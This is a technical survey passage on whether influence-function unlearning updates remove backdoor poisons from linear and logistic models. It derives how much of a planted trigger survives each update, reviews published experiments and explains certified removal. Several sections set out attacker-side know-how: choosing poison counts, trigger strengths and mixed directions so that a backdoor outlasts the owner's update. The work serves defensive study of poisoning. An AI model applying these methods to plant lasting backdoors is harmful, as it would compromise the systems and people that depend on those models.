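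The full-Hessian update does use those gradients and still leaves 91% of the gap in the example. It moves the weights in the right direction, but the step is too small because it is divided by curvature that will disappear with the poisons. When a method instead continues training on clean data that never contain the trigger, only the ridge term pushes the trigger's weight back towards zero.

Long feature vectors raise leverage too. Izzo and colleagues proved that as the features and label of a single example are multiplied by an ever larger number, the full-Hessian step for deleting it shrinks to zero. The correct change in the weights meanwhile approaches a finite value. As the multiplier grows, the example comes to supply almost all the curvature in its own direction, so its leverage h approaches 1 and the share that the update removes, 1 − h, approaches zero.

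### Logistic regression

A logistic regression model that has learned a backdoor is confident about the poisons, and confident examples contribute little curvature. This might make the update work better than it does in linear regression. But the attacker needs more poisons to make the model more confident. The two effects can be compared exactly when clean data never contain the trigger.

Suppose k identical poisons have the trigger as their only active feature, with value 1. Their margin m, which is their score in favour of the planted label, then equals the trigger weight, and the model gives the planted label probability σ(m).

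1. At the trained weights, the pull of the ridge term balances the pull of the poisons, so λm = k(1 − σ(m)).
2. The poisons' curvature is kσ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which by the first step equals λmσ(m).
3. Adding the ridge term gives a total curvature of λ(1 + mσ(m)).
4. The full-Hessian step is the poisons' total gradient, of size λm, divided by this curvature. It reduces the trigger weight by m/(1 + mσ(m)).

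The update therefore removes the share

1/(1 + mσ(m))

The update removes a smaller share of a stronger backdoor. The number of poisons and λ affect this share only through the margin.

| Margin | Poisons needed if λ = 1 | Probability of the attacker's label before | Share removed | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| 2 | about 17 | 88% | 36% | 78% |
| 3 | about 63 | 95% | 26% | 90% |
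| 5 | about 750 | 99.3% | 17% | 98.5% |

The retrained model would give 50% in every row, because an input with nothing but the trigger would score zero.

Real poisons also contain ordinary features, which help the attacker. In the spam filter with the phrase "heron ledger 88", the phrase had a weight of −5 and the other words in a planted message scored +2, so the margin in favour of "legitimate" was 3. If plenty of other mail holds the ordinary weights in place, the same derivation shows that the update would remove 1/(1 + 5σ(3)), or 17%, of the phrase's weight, moving it only from −5 to about −4.1. Spam with the phrase would then score about −2.1, and the filter would still give it an 89% probability of being legitimate.

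Izzo and colleagues measured something similar with their feature injection test. They added an artificial feature to the examples they were going to delete, set it to zero in all the others, and gave the deleted examples the same label. Retraining on the remaining examples with a ridge penalty brings the feature's weight to zero. In logistic regression on synthetic data with 1,000 features, the full-Hessian update left between 77% and 85% of the weight, depending on how many examples they deleted and how sparse the data were. The formula gives similar shares for margins between about 3.5 and 6, although it assumes identical examples and theirs varied.

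### Copies defeat the rescaled update

The rescaled influence function does little better against identical poisons. In the regression with ten poisons, each has a leverage of 0.091, so the rescaled update divides its step by 0.909 when it should divide by 0.09. The triggered score falls to +0.64, compared with +0.66 after the full-Hessian update. The doubly rescaled version multiplies the sum by a further 110/100 and lowers the score to +0.62, but the attack still succeeds every time.

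Each poison's correction assumes that the other nine copies remain and continue to supply the curvature.

This is consistent with the accuracy theorem that Rubinstein and Hopkins proved for the rescaled update. The theorem covers only a limited number of deletions, and the limit depends on how much any two examples overlap, measured with the inverse Hessian. For identical examples the overlap equals the leverage, here 0.091, so the limit is four deletions, but the attacker planted ten messages. Varying the other words in those messages would help the owner very little, because the shared trigger alone gives any two of them an overlap of about 1/11. In their own poisoning test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a single mislabelled image. This is the favourable case, because the rescaled update is the same as the leave-out update when only one example is deleted.

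### One poison can be enough

An attacker can use fewer poisons by giving each a larger trigger value. One poison with a trigger value of √10, or about 3.2, adds as much curvature along the trigger as ten poisons with a value of 1. If a single poison's only active feature has value r and no clean example uses that feature, the poison's leverage in linear regression is r²/(r² + λ). With r = 10 and λ = 1, the leverage is 0.99, so the full-Hessian update removes only 1% of the feature's weight.

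Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one planted example can be enough to create a backdoor in the first place. Earlier proofs for a single poison assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data or their exact distribution. Peinemann and colleagues require only summary information. Their theorem for linear classifiers has the following conditions:

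- The learner minimises ½‖θ‖² + C times the total hinge loss. The hinge loss of an example is max(0, 1 − yθ·x), so it is zero once the example is far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The constant C corresponds to 1/λ.
- No clean training input is longer than R, and every model output lies between −B and B.
- The attacker knows R, B, C, the number of training examples n, the type of model and the training algorithm.
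- The attacker picks a random direction without reference to the clean data. The poison is a vector of length r in that direction, labelled +1.
- The length satisfies r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)). Here τ is a number chosen so that, with high probability, the cosine of the angle between the poison and every clean input is smaller than τ in size.

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds B times the poison to an input. With high probability, the trained classifier then assigns the label +1 to every clean input altered this way. The proof uses the fact that a random direction in high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to most others. Clean examples can counteract the poison only through their small overlap with it, so a long enough poison has a larger effect than all of them combined.

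With 1,000 training examples and τ = 0.15, the condition requires a poison more than 150 times as long as the longest clean input allowed. If the attacker knows a direction in which clean inputs have no component, the requirement drops to r > 1/√C and the attack is certain to succeed. Peinemann and colleagues also proved that in this case the poisoned model gives the same outputs as the clean one on all clean inputs. The corresponding theorem for linear regression requires a somewhat longer poison, and the attacker must also be able to query the trained model to set the trigger's strength.

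Much shorter poisons worked in practice. On all five classification datasets that Peinemann and colleagues tested, one poison made the trained models give the attacker's label to every altered test input. On Spambase, a collection of email word counts, both the poison and the alteration were no longer than the longest clean example. Peinemann and colleagues did not examine whether an owner could detect such a poison.

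Their theorems cover training but not unlearning. The full-Hessian update does not apply to their classifier, because the hinge loss has no useful second derivative. It does apply to linear regression, where the leverage formula determines whether a poison survives. A poison longer than √λ in an unused direction has a leverage above one half, and the much longer poisons in the general theorem would usually have a leverage close to 1. A single long poison can therefore survive the full-Hessian update, but the rescaled update would remove it completely. The attacker needs several similar poisons to defeat both updates.

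### What a planning attacker would optimise

An attacker who knows the owner's update rule can choose poisons for their effect after the rule has run. Let P be the planted set, θ*(P) the model trained on the clean data together with P, and U(P) the model that the owner obtains by applying the update to remove P. The problem is to choose P so as to

maximise the attack success rate of U(P)

subject to three kinds of limit. P may contain at most k examples. Each one must be an input that the attacker can actually submit, such as a readable message with a trigger of limited size. The attacker may also want θ*(P) to remain accurate on ordinary inputs, so that nobody becomes suspicious too early. The problem has two levels, since each candidate P requires solving a training problem before one can calculate the update. In linear regression both levels have closed formulas.

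An ordinary backdoor attacker solves the same problem with θ*(P) in place of U(P), and the best choice can differ. Flynn and colleagues considered an attacker who can choose the trigger's strength in training but must use a fixed strength at test time, as with a sticker of limited size on a road sign. They proved that the attack works best at a finite training strength. Above that strength, the model can fit the planted label with a smaller weight on the trigger, so the fixed test trigger has less effect.

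The regression with ten poisons also has such a peak, and the peak moves when the attacker plans for the update. In the table, only the trigger's value in the poisons varies.

| Trigger value in the poisons | Trigger weight before the update | Trigger weight after the full-Hessian update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.63 |
| 0.55 | 2.65 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

An attacker who ignored unlearning would choose a value of about 0.33. One who expected the full-Hessian update would choose about 0.55, which makes the backdoor weaker at first but increases leverage. The best value depends on λ, which the attacker may have to guess.

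Using more than one kind of poison could make the update activate the backdoor. The surviving share differs between directions, so the update can preserve one part of the poisons' effect while removing another. Suppose the retrained score of a triggered input is −1. The planted examples add 2 to it through a direction with a surviving share of 0.9, and subtract 1.5 through a direction with a share of 0.2. The poisoned model gives a score of −0.5, which is the correct label. After the update, the two contributions are +1.8 and −0.3, so the score becomes +0.5 and the backdoor works. It is uncertain whether real input limits permit this, but Koh and colleagues constructed synthetic data in which the full-Hessian estimate of a change in a test score had the opposite sign to the leave-out estimate.

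The closest published attack, described in *Hard to Forget* (Marchant et al., 2021), aims to slow unlearning down rather than preserve a backdoor. The paper assumes that users can make limited changes to their data and then request deletion. The attacker designs these changes against an approximate update. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), the planted data increase the update's error until it exceeds a permitted threshold and the owner has to retrain. A backdoor attacker wants to avoid retraining, and would instead look for an error that is large on triggered inputs and that the owner does not notice.

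A backdoor can survive unlearning even if the attacker did not plan for it. Pawelczyk and colleagues used existing poisoning attacks and a simple one of their own based on random noise, without tuning any of them to resist removal. None of the eight unlearning methods they tried on neural networks removed every type of poison. They did not test an influence-function update, but the ten-poison regression shows that an untuned attack can also survive the full-Hessian rule if a rare trigger is repeated in several examples.

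### What the leave-out update leaves open

In linear regression, the leave-out update gives the retrained model exactly, so it removes the effect of any poisons if the owner's list of them is complete. In logistic regression, the update is also exact for the trigger weight when clean data never contain the trigger, because the ridge term is then the only part of J₋ that depends on that weight. This term is quadratic, so one Newton step brings the weight to zero regardless of how many poisons there were or how confidently the model classified them.

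An attacker therefore has to use a trigger that some clean examples also contain. In logistic regression, the curvature of those examples depends on their scores. The leave-out update calculates this curvature at θ*, where the poisons have shifted the scores, and holds it fixed all the way to θ₋.

Suppose the trigger is a word that also appears in 40 genuine spam messages, and the other words in each one add up to a score of +4. Plenty of other mail fixes the weights of those other words, so only the trigger word's weight can change. The attacker plants 48 messages with the same contents, labelled legitimate. Training with λ = 1 gives the trigger word a weight of −4, so all 88 messages score zero. A spam message whose other words add up to only +1 can then get past the filter by including the trigger word.

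| Model | Weight on the trigger word | Score of the milder spam with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | −4.00 | −3.00 |
| After the full-Hessian update | −2.96 | −1.96 |
| After the leave-out update | −1.82 | −0.82 |
| Retrained | +0.46 | +1.46 |

The backdoor survives the leave-out update because the Newton step stops short of the minimum of J₋. The step is calculated from the curvature at a weight of −4, where the 40 clean messages are on the boundary and each contributes the largest possible curvature, 0.25. As the weight rises, the filter assigns these messages a higher probability of being spam, and their curvature drops. The slope of J₋ therefore moves toward zero more slowly than it would if the curvature stayed constant. At the updated weight the slope is still about −5.9, and a second Newton step from there would make the milder message's score positive.

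Poisoning can also make the update overshoot. Suppose the other words in the 40 clean messages score +1 instead of +4, and the attacker plants 84 messages whose other words still score +4. The trigger word again gets a weight of about −4, so the clean messages now score −3 and the filter is confidently wrong about them. They contribute a steep slope and very little curvature, which makes the leave-out step far too long. It moves the weight to about +11, while retraining would give +1.96. This removes the backdoor, but the filter would treat almost any legitimate message containing the word as spam.

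The published error bounds for the leave-out update depend on the same quantities. The standard bound, which Rubinstein and Hopkins restate in their paper on Newton steps, grows with the square of the number of deletions and with how fast the remaining data's Hessian changes as the weights move. It also grows with the inverse cube of the remaining data's smallest curvature, as does Koh and colleagues' bound. An attacker would therefore look for directions in which the remaining data have little curvature and that curvature changes quickly.

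Rubinstein and Hopkins obtained sharper results for logistic regression on normally distributed features, with both the number of deletions k and the number of features d much smaller than √n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the leave-out error is of order kd/n² for a random forget set and (k² + kd)/n² for the worst set of the same size. The difference between the leave-out and full-Hessian results is of order (k² + √k·d^1.5)/n² for the worst set.

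The leave-out update is therefore much more accurate than the full-Hessian update when d is much larger than k, even for the worst forget set. If k is much larger than d, the k² term dominates both expressions, and the theorem no longer guarantees a large advantage. Even the worst set in this theorem contains only examples drawn from the same normal distribution as the rest, but an attacker can plant examples that this distribution would almost never produce.

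## What have experiments found, on ordinary data and on poisons?

According to the formulas, the full-Hessian update is accurate when the forget set supplies little of the curvature in every direction, and poor when it supplies most of the curvature in at least one direction. Most ordinary deletions supply little in every direction, and researchers have tested them with logistic regression on many real datasets. They have tested poisons much less, and usually with neural networks or other unlearning methods.

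### Removing groups of ordinary examples

Koh and colleagues tried to find groups of training examples for which the full-Hessian estimate would fail. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets of hospital records, emails, images and medical text, with 1,800 to 55,000 examples each. From each dataset they built 1,700 groups, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training set. Some groups consisted of examples that shared a feature value or formed a cluster, some were random, and some contained the examples with the largest estimated effect on a particular test input. They then retrained the model without each group and compared the actual change with the estimated one.

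The estimates put the groups in nearly the right order. The rank correlation between estimated and real effects, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, was between 0.89 and 0.99. This close match in order surprised Koh and colleagues, who had expected poor estimates for clusters in which no single example matters much but the whole group does. The estimated sizes were much less accurate, and the real effect was usually larger than the estimate.

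The formula for group leverage shows that some shortfall is unavoidable with groups this large. If examples far outnumber features, a random quarter of the data supplies about a quarter of the curvature in every direction, so the full-Hessian step for that quarter is about 75% as long as the leave-out step.

When removing a group lowered the loss on a test input, the estimates were not consistently too small. A likely reason is that the logistic loss flattens out as it approaches zero, while the estimate is linear and can go below zero. Removing poisons should likewise lower the loss on triggered inputs, measured against their correct labels. An owner who looked only at the estimated fall in loss might therefore expect a larger improvement than even retraining would bring, although the update had moved the weights too little. The owner can avoid this mistake by running the updated model on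 triggered inputs.

The leave-out update was much closer to retraining. Koh and colleagues found that it estimated the actual effects accurately on the four datasets where they tried it, with somewhat more error on the hospital records. They also found that the full-Hessian estimates ranked the groups better as λ increased.

Rubinstein and Hopkins ran a similar comparison when they introduced the rescaled update. They used logistic regression with mild regularisation on six datasets. For the images, sounds and film reviews, a neural network had already converted each item into a fixed list of features, and they trained only the logistic model that took those features as input.

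| Dataset | Task | Features (d) | Training examples (n) | d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |
| CatDog | cat or dog | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | car or truck | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| ESC-50 | natural or artificial sound | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Enron | spam or legitimate email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| DogFish | dog or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |

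The last column is an upper limit on the average leverage of a training example. For DogFish the limit is above 1, which is uninformative because leverage is always below 1. Only the ridge term keeps the leverages down in that dataset.

They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, both at random and in clusters, from every dataset except IMDB, which they kept for a separate test. They compared the estimated and real changes in the predictions, test loss and training loss. The full-Hessian estimates typically underestimated the changes, while the rescaled and leave-out estimates were both close to the results of retraining. The groups were much smaller than the largest ones in the earlier study, so the general loss of curvature can explain only a few percentage points of the shortfall. The rest must come from the high leverage of the removed examples.

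Two further tests support this explanation. On the whole IMDB dataset, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the full-Hessian and rescaled estimates were similar. With fewer reviews but the same 512 features, the full-Hessian estimates got worse while the rescaled ones remained accurate. On DogFish, they varied λ instead. The full-Hessian estimate was accurate only with strong regularisation, which lowers every leverage, while the rescaled estimate was accurate at every λ tested.

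These experiments are good evidence that the rescaled update can handle ordinary deletions, but they are little evidence about repeated triggers. Real emails and photographs vary, whereas the rescaled update failed in the ten-poison regression because the poisons were copies of one another.

### How fast the errors grow

Rubinstein and Hopkins found in their paper on Newton steps that, for a random forget set, the leave-out error is of order kd/n², where k is the number of deletions, d the number of features and n the number of examples. The difference between the leave-out and full-Hessian results is of order √(kd)·(k + d)/n². They proved upper and lower bounds for both quantities that match up to logarithmic factors.

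The error rates are easier to interpret as shares of the distance the weights should move. With normally distributed features, each example's gradient has length about √d. Gradients from k random examples point in mostly unrelated directions, so their sum has length about √(kd). The curvature is proportional to n, so the correct move is about √(kd)/n. Dividing the two error rates by this distance gives the following shares, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

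| Update | Share of the correct move that it misses |
|---|---|
| Leave-out | √(kd)/n |
| Full-Hessian | (k + d)/n |

The share of the correct move that the full-Hessian update misses has two parts. The first, k/n, is the share of the data deleted, which takes with it the same share of the curvature in every direction. The second, d/n, is roughly the average leverage of one example. If 4 random examples are deleted from a million in a model with 100 features, the full-Hessian update misses about 0.01% of the correct move and the leave-out update misses about 0.002%. Either is accurate enough in this case, but in the ten-poison regression the full-Hessian update missed 91%.

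For the worst forget set, the k² term can dominate, so deleting ten times as many examples can make the error a hundred times as large.

None of the six datasets meets the theorem's condition that k and d be far smaller than √n. IMDB comes closest, with 512 features and a √n of 200, while Enron has 3,294 features and a √n of 64. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe the theorem's setting as a deliberately simple model and do not expect the behaviour to change abruptly outside it.

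They also proved a more general result that does not require normally distributed features. The leave-out update ends close to the retrained model if the remaining-data loss has enough curvature around the update's endpoint and that curvature changes only mildly along the way. Earlier theorems required strong curvature everywhere. A poison can violate the second condition. In the example of a trigger word that also appeared in 40 genuine spam messages, the curvature of J₋ along the word's weight is 11 at the poisoned model and about 1.5 at the retrained one.

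### One mislabelled image

Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested their estimates on a simple kind of poison. They added a mislabelled test image from the car-or-truck problem to the training set, in one case a photograph of a car labelled as a truck. They trained logistic regression on this enlarged set and estimated how removing the image would change the model's score for that same image. The full-Hessian estimates tended to be too small, and the rescaled estimates were much closer to the changes that retraining produced.

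Since the rescaled and leave-out updates are the same for a single deletion, this experiment also shows that one Newton step worked well on a real poison in a convex model.

The mislabelled image has no trigger and mainly affects the model's answer for one photograph, so it tests how the updates handle a single influential mistake, not a rule that many inputs can activate. Rubinstein and Hopkins also point out that attacks of this type could fool a poison detector that ranks examples by full-Hessian influence. High leverage makes the estimated influence too small, so a harmful example can look less important than it is.

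### How far poisons move a convex model

In their first convex test, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression to sort images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into ten classes, using 4,096 features computed by a ResNet-18 image network. The training set had 50,000 images, of which 384 were poisons. Some of the attacks aimed to lower the model's overall accuracy and others to make it misclassify a chosen test image, but none used a trigger.

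Removing the poisons changed the weights much more than removing 384 random clean images did, although each group made up less than 1% of the data.

Gradient descent moves the weights in many small steps, so it may not cover a long distance in the time available. For influence-function updates, distance does not affect the surviving share in linear regression. It matters more in logistic regression, where the curvature can differ greatly between the two models.

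The second test was the linear regression in which undoing the poisons required a move nearly perpendicular to gradient descent on clean data. Pawelczyk and colleagues generated 10,000 clean examples with 1,000 features. The first 50 features had a variance of 1 and determined the labels. The other 950 had a variance of 0.0001. The researchers then added 1,000 poisons designed to damage the model.

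For comparison, they removed enough clean examples to require a change of the same size as removing the 1,000 poisons did. This took 3,200 examples, even though all of them came from the same half of the data, whose labels followed a different rule from the other half's.

We can estimate from this set-up how an influence-function update would have done. The 10,000 clean examples supply a total curvature of about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 along each of the 950 quiet features, and about 10,000 along each of the first 50. A single poison with a value of 1 in a quiet feature would supply about half the curvature there, and a hundred such poisons about 99%. We would expect a change nearly perpendicular to the clean gradients if the poisons worked mainly through the quiet features. In that case, the full-Hessian update would have left most of their effect in place.

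The ten-poison regression shows why continued training on clean data is so slow in these directions. After the poisons are removed, J₋ has a curvature of 101 along the ordinary feature and 1 along the trigger. Gradient descent needs a step size small enough for the direction with the highest curvature, usually 1/101. The first step then corrects the ordinary weight completely but reduces the trigger weight by only 1%. The triggered input gets its correct label after 60 passes through the data, compared with seven applications of the full-Hessian update or one of the leave-out update.

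### Other unlearning methods on poisoned networks

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods on neural networks. Two continue training on the remaining data, one of them with added noise. Another changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, and a fourth combines this with continued training. Two change only the last layers of the network, one by retraining them from scratch and the other by training them further. SCRUB trains a new model to imitate the old one except on the forget set. Selective synaptic dampening, or SSD, shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the other data.

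Each method could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. Continued training worked fairly well against attacks on general accuracy. With 1,250 poisons in CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 69.6%. Ten further epochs, or passes through the remaining data, raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining for the same number of epochs. The same method usually failed against poisons aimed at particular images, but the model's overall accuracy stayed high, so checking that accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

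A common privacy test, membership inference, was also misleading. It uses a model's loss to infer whether an example was in the training set, and by this measure most of the eight methods appeared to have removed the forget set. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues added faint random noise to some training images, they found traces of that noise in the models' gradients after unlearning with every method.

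Of the eight methods, SSD is the closest to influence-function unlearning. For each weight, it compares the forget set's contribution to the Fisher information with that of the training data. In logistic regression, the Fisher information is the curvature of the loss, so SSD finds weights where the forget set contributes a large share of the curvature. A rare trigger would stand out in this comparison. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite earlier work in which SSD partly removed backdoors with a visible trigger, even when given an incomplete list of poisons, but it failed against their own attacks. The type of poison may explain the difference, since their attacks on images altered the examples slightly and used no repeated pattern.

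### Influence-type updates on poisoned models

Warnecke and colleagues tested their influence-function updates on convex and non-convex models, but used poisons only on the non-convex one. The convex tests used logistic regression on spam, Android malware, diabetes and income data. They removed whole features from the first two datasets, such as people's names in the emails, and replaced individual values in the other two, such as a person's age or sex.

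The measure of success was the gradient residual, which is zero only at the retrained model. On three of the four datasets, the second-order update, which uses the full Hessian, left a residual about ten times smaller than the other methods did. The residual grew with the number of features removed or changed. On the malware data, the update took 0.63 seconds and retraining took 6.82 seconds. These results support using the full Hessian for corrections that affect many examples slightly, but we can't infer from them how it would handle a few examples that supply nearly all the curvature in one direction.

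For the poison test, Warnecke and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as "cat" and "truck", on 2,500 to 10,000 training images. The network reached 87% accuracy on clean data, and the attack lowered this by about ten percentage points on average. They then applied their updates to restore the correct labels.

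With 2,500 wrong labels, the first-order and second-order updates both nearly restored the original accuracy. With 10,000, neither the updates nor continued training on the corrected data repaired the damage sufficiently. The second-order update took about 21 seconds, while retraining took more than 15 minutes.

The missing-curvature problem is probably not the main cause of this failure, since correcting labels does not change the curvature of a linear or logistic model. Warnecke and colleagues updated only the network's last, fully connected layers, in batches of 512 images. Unlike a linear or logistic model, the network also had earlier layers that had learned from the wrong labels, and these stayed as they were. The experiment did not include a trigger, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

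*GIF* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more favourable result for models that learn from graphs, which are networks of linked items. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, Wu's team added harmful links to a graph and found that both a standard influence-function update and their own extension of it could reduce the damage.

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, tested an influence-type update on a backdoor. They used federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. One of the ten clients was malicious and put a trigger in half of its training images. The model was a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, so it was not convex.

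| Model | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 84.35% | 72.65% | – |
| After the update | 71.37% | 72.61% | 4.3 seconds |
| Retrained | 9.64% | 72.58% | 1,868 seconds |

The update lowered the attack success rate by 13 percentage points, whereas retraining lowered it by almost 75. The update therefore removed only about 17% of the backdoor's effect. All three models had practically the same accuracy on clean images, so clean accuracy did not reveal the difference. Mahdavi and colleagues recommend using the update as a quick first defence and then retraining.

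This result is consistent with the leverage formula, which gives similar shares for strong backdoors, but other features of the published algorithm could also explain it. The algorithm subtracts the inverse Hessian times the forget set's gradient, whereas the removal update adds it. Taken literally, that step would make the model fit the forgotten data better, though this may only be an error in the printed formula. The algorithm also limits each client's step to 1% of the length of the whole weight vector, and the server then averages that step with zero steps from unaffected clients. Even a correct update could remove very little of a backdoor under such a limit. Finally, the algorithm calculates the curvature only from the affected client's data. The experiment shows that this method left most of a backdoor in a neural network, but we cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from the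 influence-function approximation.

In a separate test of ordinary deletion, the same method reduced the success of membership inference to 0.499, almost exactly the retrained model's 0.50. This agrees with Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding that a method can pass a standard privacy test on ordinary data and still be unreliable for removing poisons.

### What makes a simple classifier learn a backdoor

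Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, studied the conditions under which simple classifiers learn a backdoor. They multiplied the loss on the poisons by a number β and raised β from 0, which gives the clean model, to 1, which gives the poisoned one. They did not test unlearning, but the derivation of the full-Hessian update follows the same path in reverse, with w in place of β. They measured how easily a model learned the backdoor by how quickly its loss on triggered test images fell as β began to rise.

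Their convex models included logistic regression, ridge classifiers and support vector machines. They trained each model on 1,500 examples to distinguish two kinds of image, such as the digits 7 and 1. The trigger for the digits was a random patch of 3 × 3 pixels in a corner, which they enlarged to 6 × 6 in some tests. They also varied λ and the share of poisons (1%, 10% or 20%).

An earlier version, *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), gives the results in full. Models learned the backdoor faster with a smaller λ, more poisons, or a larger or more visible trigger. With weak regularisation, even a small share of poisons was enough for a model to learn the backdoor. Strongly regularised models generally learned it slowly, and some settings gave high accuracy on clean images while the backdoor mostly failed. According to one sentence in the paper, these settings have low regularisation for linear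 classifiers, but that contradicts both the learning curves and the paper's advice to regularise as much as the required accuracy allows.

These experiments enlarged the trigger both in training and at test time, so the finding about larger triggers is consistent with the proof by Flynn and colleagues that a trigger can be too strong in training.

The learning curves also help to explain when unlearning fails. Take a linear regression with λ = 1 and ten poisons that contain only the trigger, set to 1, and are labeled 1. The trigger's weight is 10β/(10β + 1), which rises at a rate of 10 at β = 0 but only 0.08 at β = 1. The model has learned nearly the whole backdoor long before β reaches 1. The full-Hessian update follows the nearly flat slope at β = 1 back to β = 0, so it removes only 9% of the weight. With λ = 100, the rates are 0.10 and 0.08, so the curve is almost straight and the update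 removes 91% of a much smaller weight.

The rows show how λ affects both training and the update in the regression with ten poisons and 100 clean examples. Only λ changes between rows, and a positive score means the attack succeeds.

| λ | Group leverage | Triggered score before the update | Triggered score after the full-Hessian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | +0.98 | +0.96 |
| 1 | 0.91 | +0.82 | +0.66 |
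| 3 | 0.77 | +0.56 | +0.21 |
| 10 | 0.52 | +0.09 | −0.39 |
| 30 | 0.29 | −0.25 | −0.62 |

At λ = 10 the backdoor barely works and the update removes it. At λ = 30 the model never learns it, as in the favourable settings of the image experiments. Every model in the table still classifies all clean examples correctly, but only because one feature determines their labels perfectly. On real data, strong regularisation can reduce accuracy, and *Backdoor Learning Curves* describes the choice of λ as a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to backdoors.

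### Backdoors designed to survive the update

We found no published experiment in which an attacker designed a backdoor to survive an influence-function update to a linear or logistic model. Apart from the slow-down attack in *Hard to Forget*, the nearest case is in *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models*, where Huang, Xiong and colleagues optimised triggers for image generators. The triggers made the generators produce content again after other unlearning methods had supposedly removed it.

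There is little direct evidence even for attackers who make no special preparations. The poisoning experiments on convex models used no triggers, and the backdoor experiment with an influence-type update used a neural network. The closest measurement is the feature injection test by Izzo and colleagues, which used synthetic data and measured the weight on an artificial feature rather than the attack success rate.

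An experimenter could fill this gap by planting a phrase in some of the Enron emails, training a logistic model, applying the full-Hessian and leave-out updates, and comparing the updated models' attack success rates with that of a retrained model. Retraining on about 4,000 messages should take seconds, so the experimenter could repeat the test for many triggers, poison counts and values of λ.

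## What does certified removal guarantee, and how can poisons make it expensive?

Experiments cannot cover every forget set an attacker might plant, so an owner may prefer a mathematical guarantee. Guo and colleagues built one around the leave-out update. Their scheme adds a random term to the training loss, keeps a running total of how wrong the updates could be, and retrains the model when that total gets too high. If the owner follows the scheme correctly, planted examples cannot keep much influence, but they can force retraining much sooner.

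### What the certificate promises

Suppose training involves some randomness, so the same data can lead to different models with different probabilities. The owner could get a model without the forget set by training on everything and then updating, or by retraining on the remaining data. The update satisfies (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set S of possible models,

P(updated model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

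and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. Both must hold for every training set and every removed example. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell an updated model from a retrained one. Guo and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 and often used ε = 1, which allows a probability to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

The inequality comes from differential privacy, which requires that no single example have much effect on the trained model. A differentially private model needs no update because it never depended much on the deleted example, but most such models lose a lot of accuracy.

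The definition covers every training set, including poisoned ones. Let S be the set of models that give the attacker's label to a particular triggered message. If a retrained model is in S with a probability of 3%, then with ε = 1 an updated model is in S with a probability of at most 8.2%. Averaging over many messages gives the same limit for the attack success rate. The limit is weaker when the retrained model is often wrong anyway. If its rate is 40%, the updated model's rate could be as high as 78%. The definition permits rates this high, but a typical update should do much better.

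### Bounding the gradient residual

The leave-out update would produce exactly the retrained model if the curvature of J₋ stayed constant along the step. The gradient residual is therefore the difference between the average curvature along the step and the curvature at its start, multiplied by the step. In the "invoice" filter, the curvature starts at 3.5 and averages 3.36 over a step of 0.857, so the residual is about 0.12.

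Guo and colleagues proved two upper bounds on the residual's length. Both assume that no feature vector is longer than 1. The worst-case bound for one removal is

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where C is the greatest possible length of one example's gradient, and γ limits how fast the loss's second derivative changes with the score. For logistic regression they use C = 1 and γ = ¼. (Here λ follows their convention, so the factor in the ridge penalty is λn/2.) The owner can calculate this bound without looking at the data.

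The data-dependent bound uses the actual step s:

γ × ‖X‖ × ‖s‖ × ‖Xs‖

X is the matrix with one row for each remaining example, and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which X can lengthen a vector. The product Xs lists how much the step s changes each remaining example's score.

The difference between the bounds is large even in the "invoice" filter. The six deleted messages have gradients no longer than 1 and the curvature is at least 1, so the step cannot be longer than 6. With ten remaining messages that contain the word, the worst-case bound is ¼ × 10 × 6² = 90. The data-dependent bound is 1.8, and the actual residual is 0.12. Guo and colleagues found the same ranking on real images, with worst-case bounds several orders of magnitude above the data-dependent ones, which were still far above the true residuals.

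### The random term and the error budget

Even a small residual can reveal information about the deleted example, because the residual's direction may depend on that example. To hide this information, the owner adds b·θ to the training loss, where b contains one random number for each weight, drawn with standard deviation σ. The owner keeps this term in the loss when removing examples, so it does not appear in the forget set's gradient or Hessian.

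Suppose an update ends with a residual u. The updated weights are then exactly those that perfect retraining would have produced if the random vector had been b − u instead of b. Someone who examines the model would have to tell b − u from an ordinary draw of b, which is hard if u is short compared with σ. Guo and colleagues proved that the certificate holds as long as the residual is no longer than

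σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

This is the error budget. The procedure for using it has four steps.

1. Draw b, train the model with the random term, and set the running total to zero.
2. For each deletion, calculate the leave-out step and its data-dependent bound.
3. Add that bound to the running total.
4. If the total is within the budget, apply the step. If not, retrain on the remaining data with a new b and start again from zero.

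With ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 and σ = 10, the budget is about 2.3. For 12,000 examples and λ = 0.001, the worst-case bound on a single removal is 83, so an owner who relied on it would have to retrain for every removal. The data-dependent bound makes the scheme practical.

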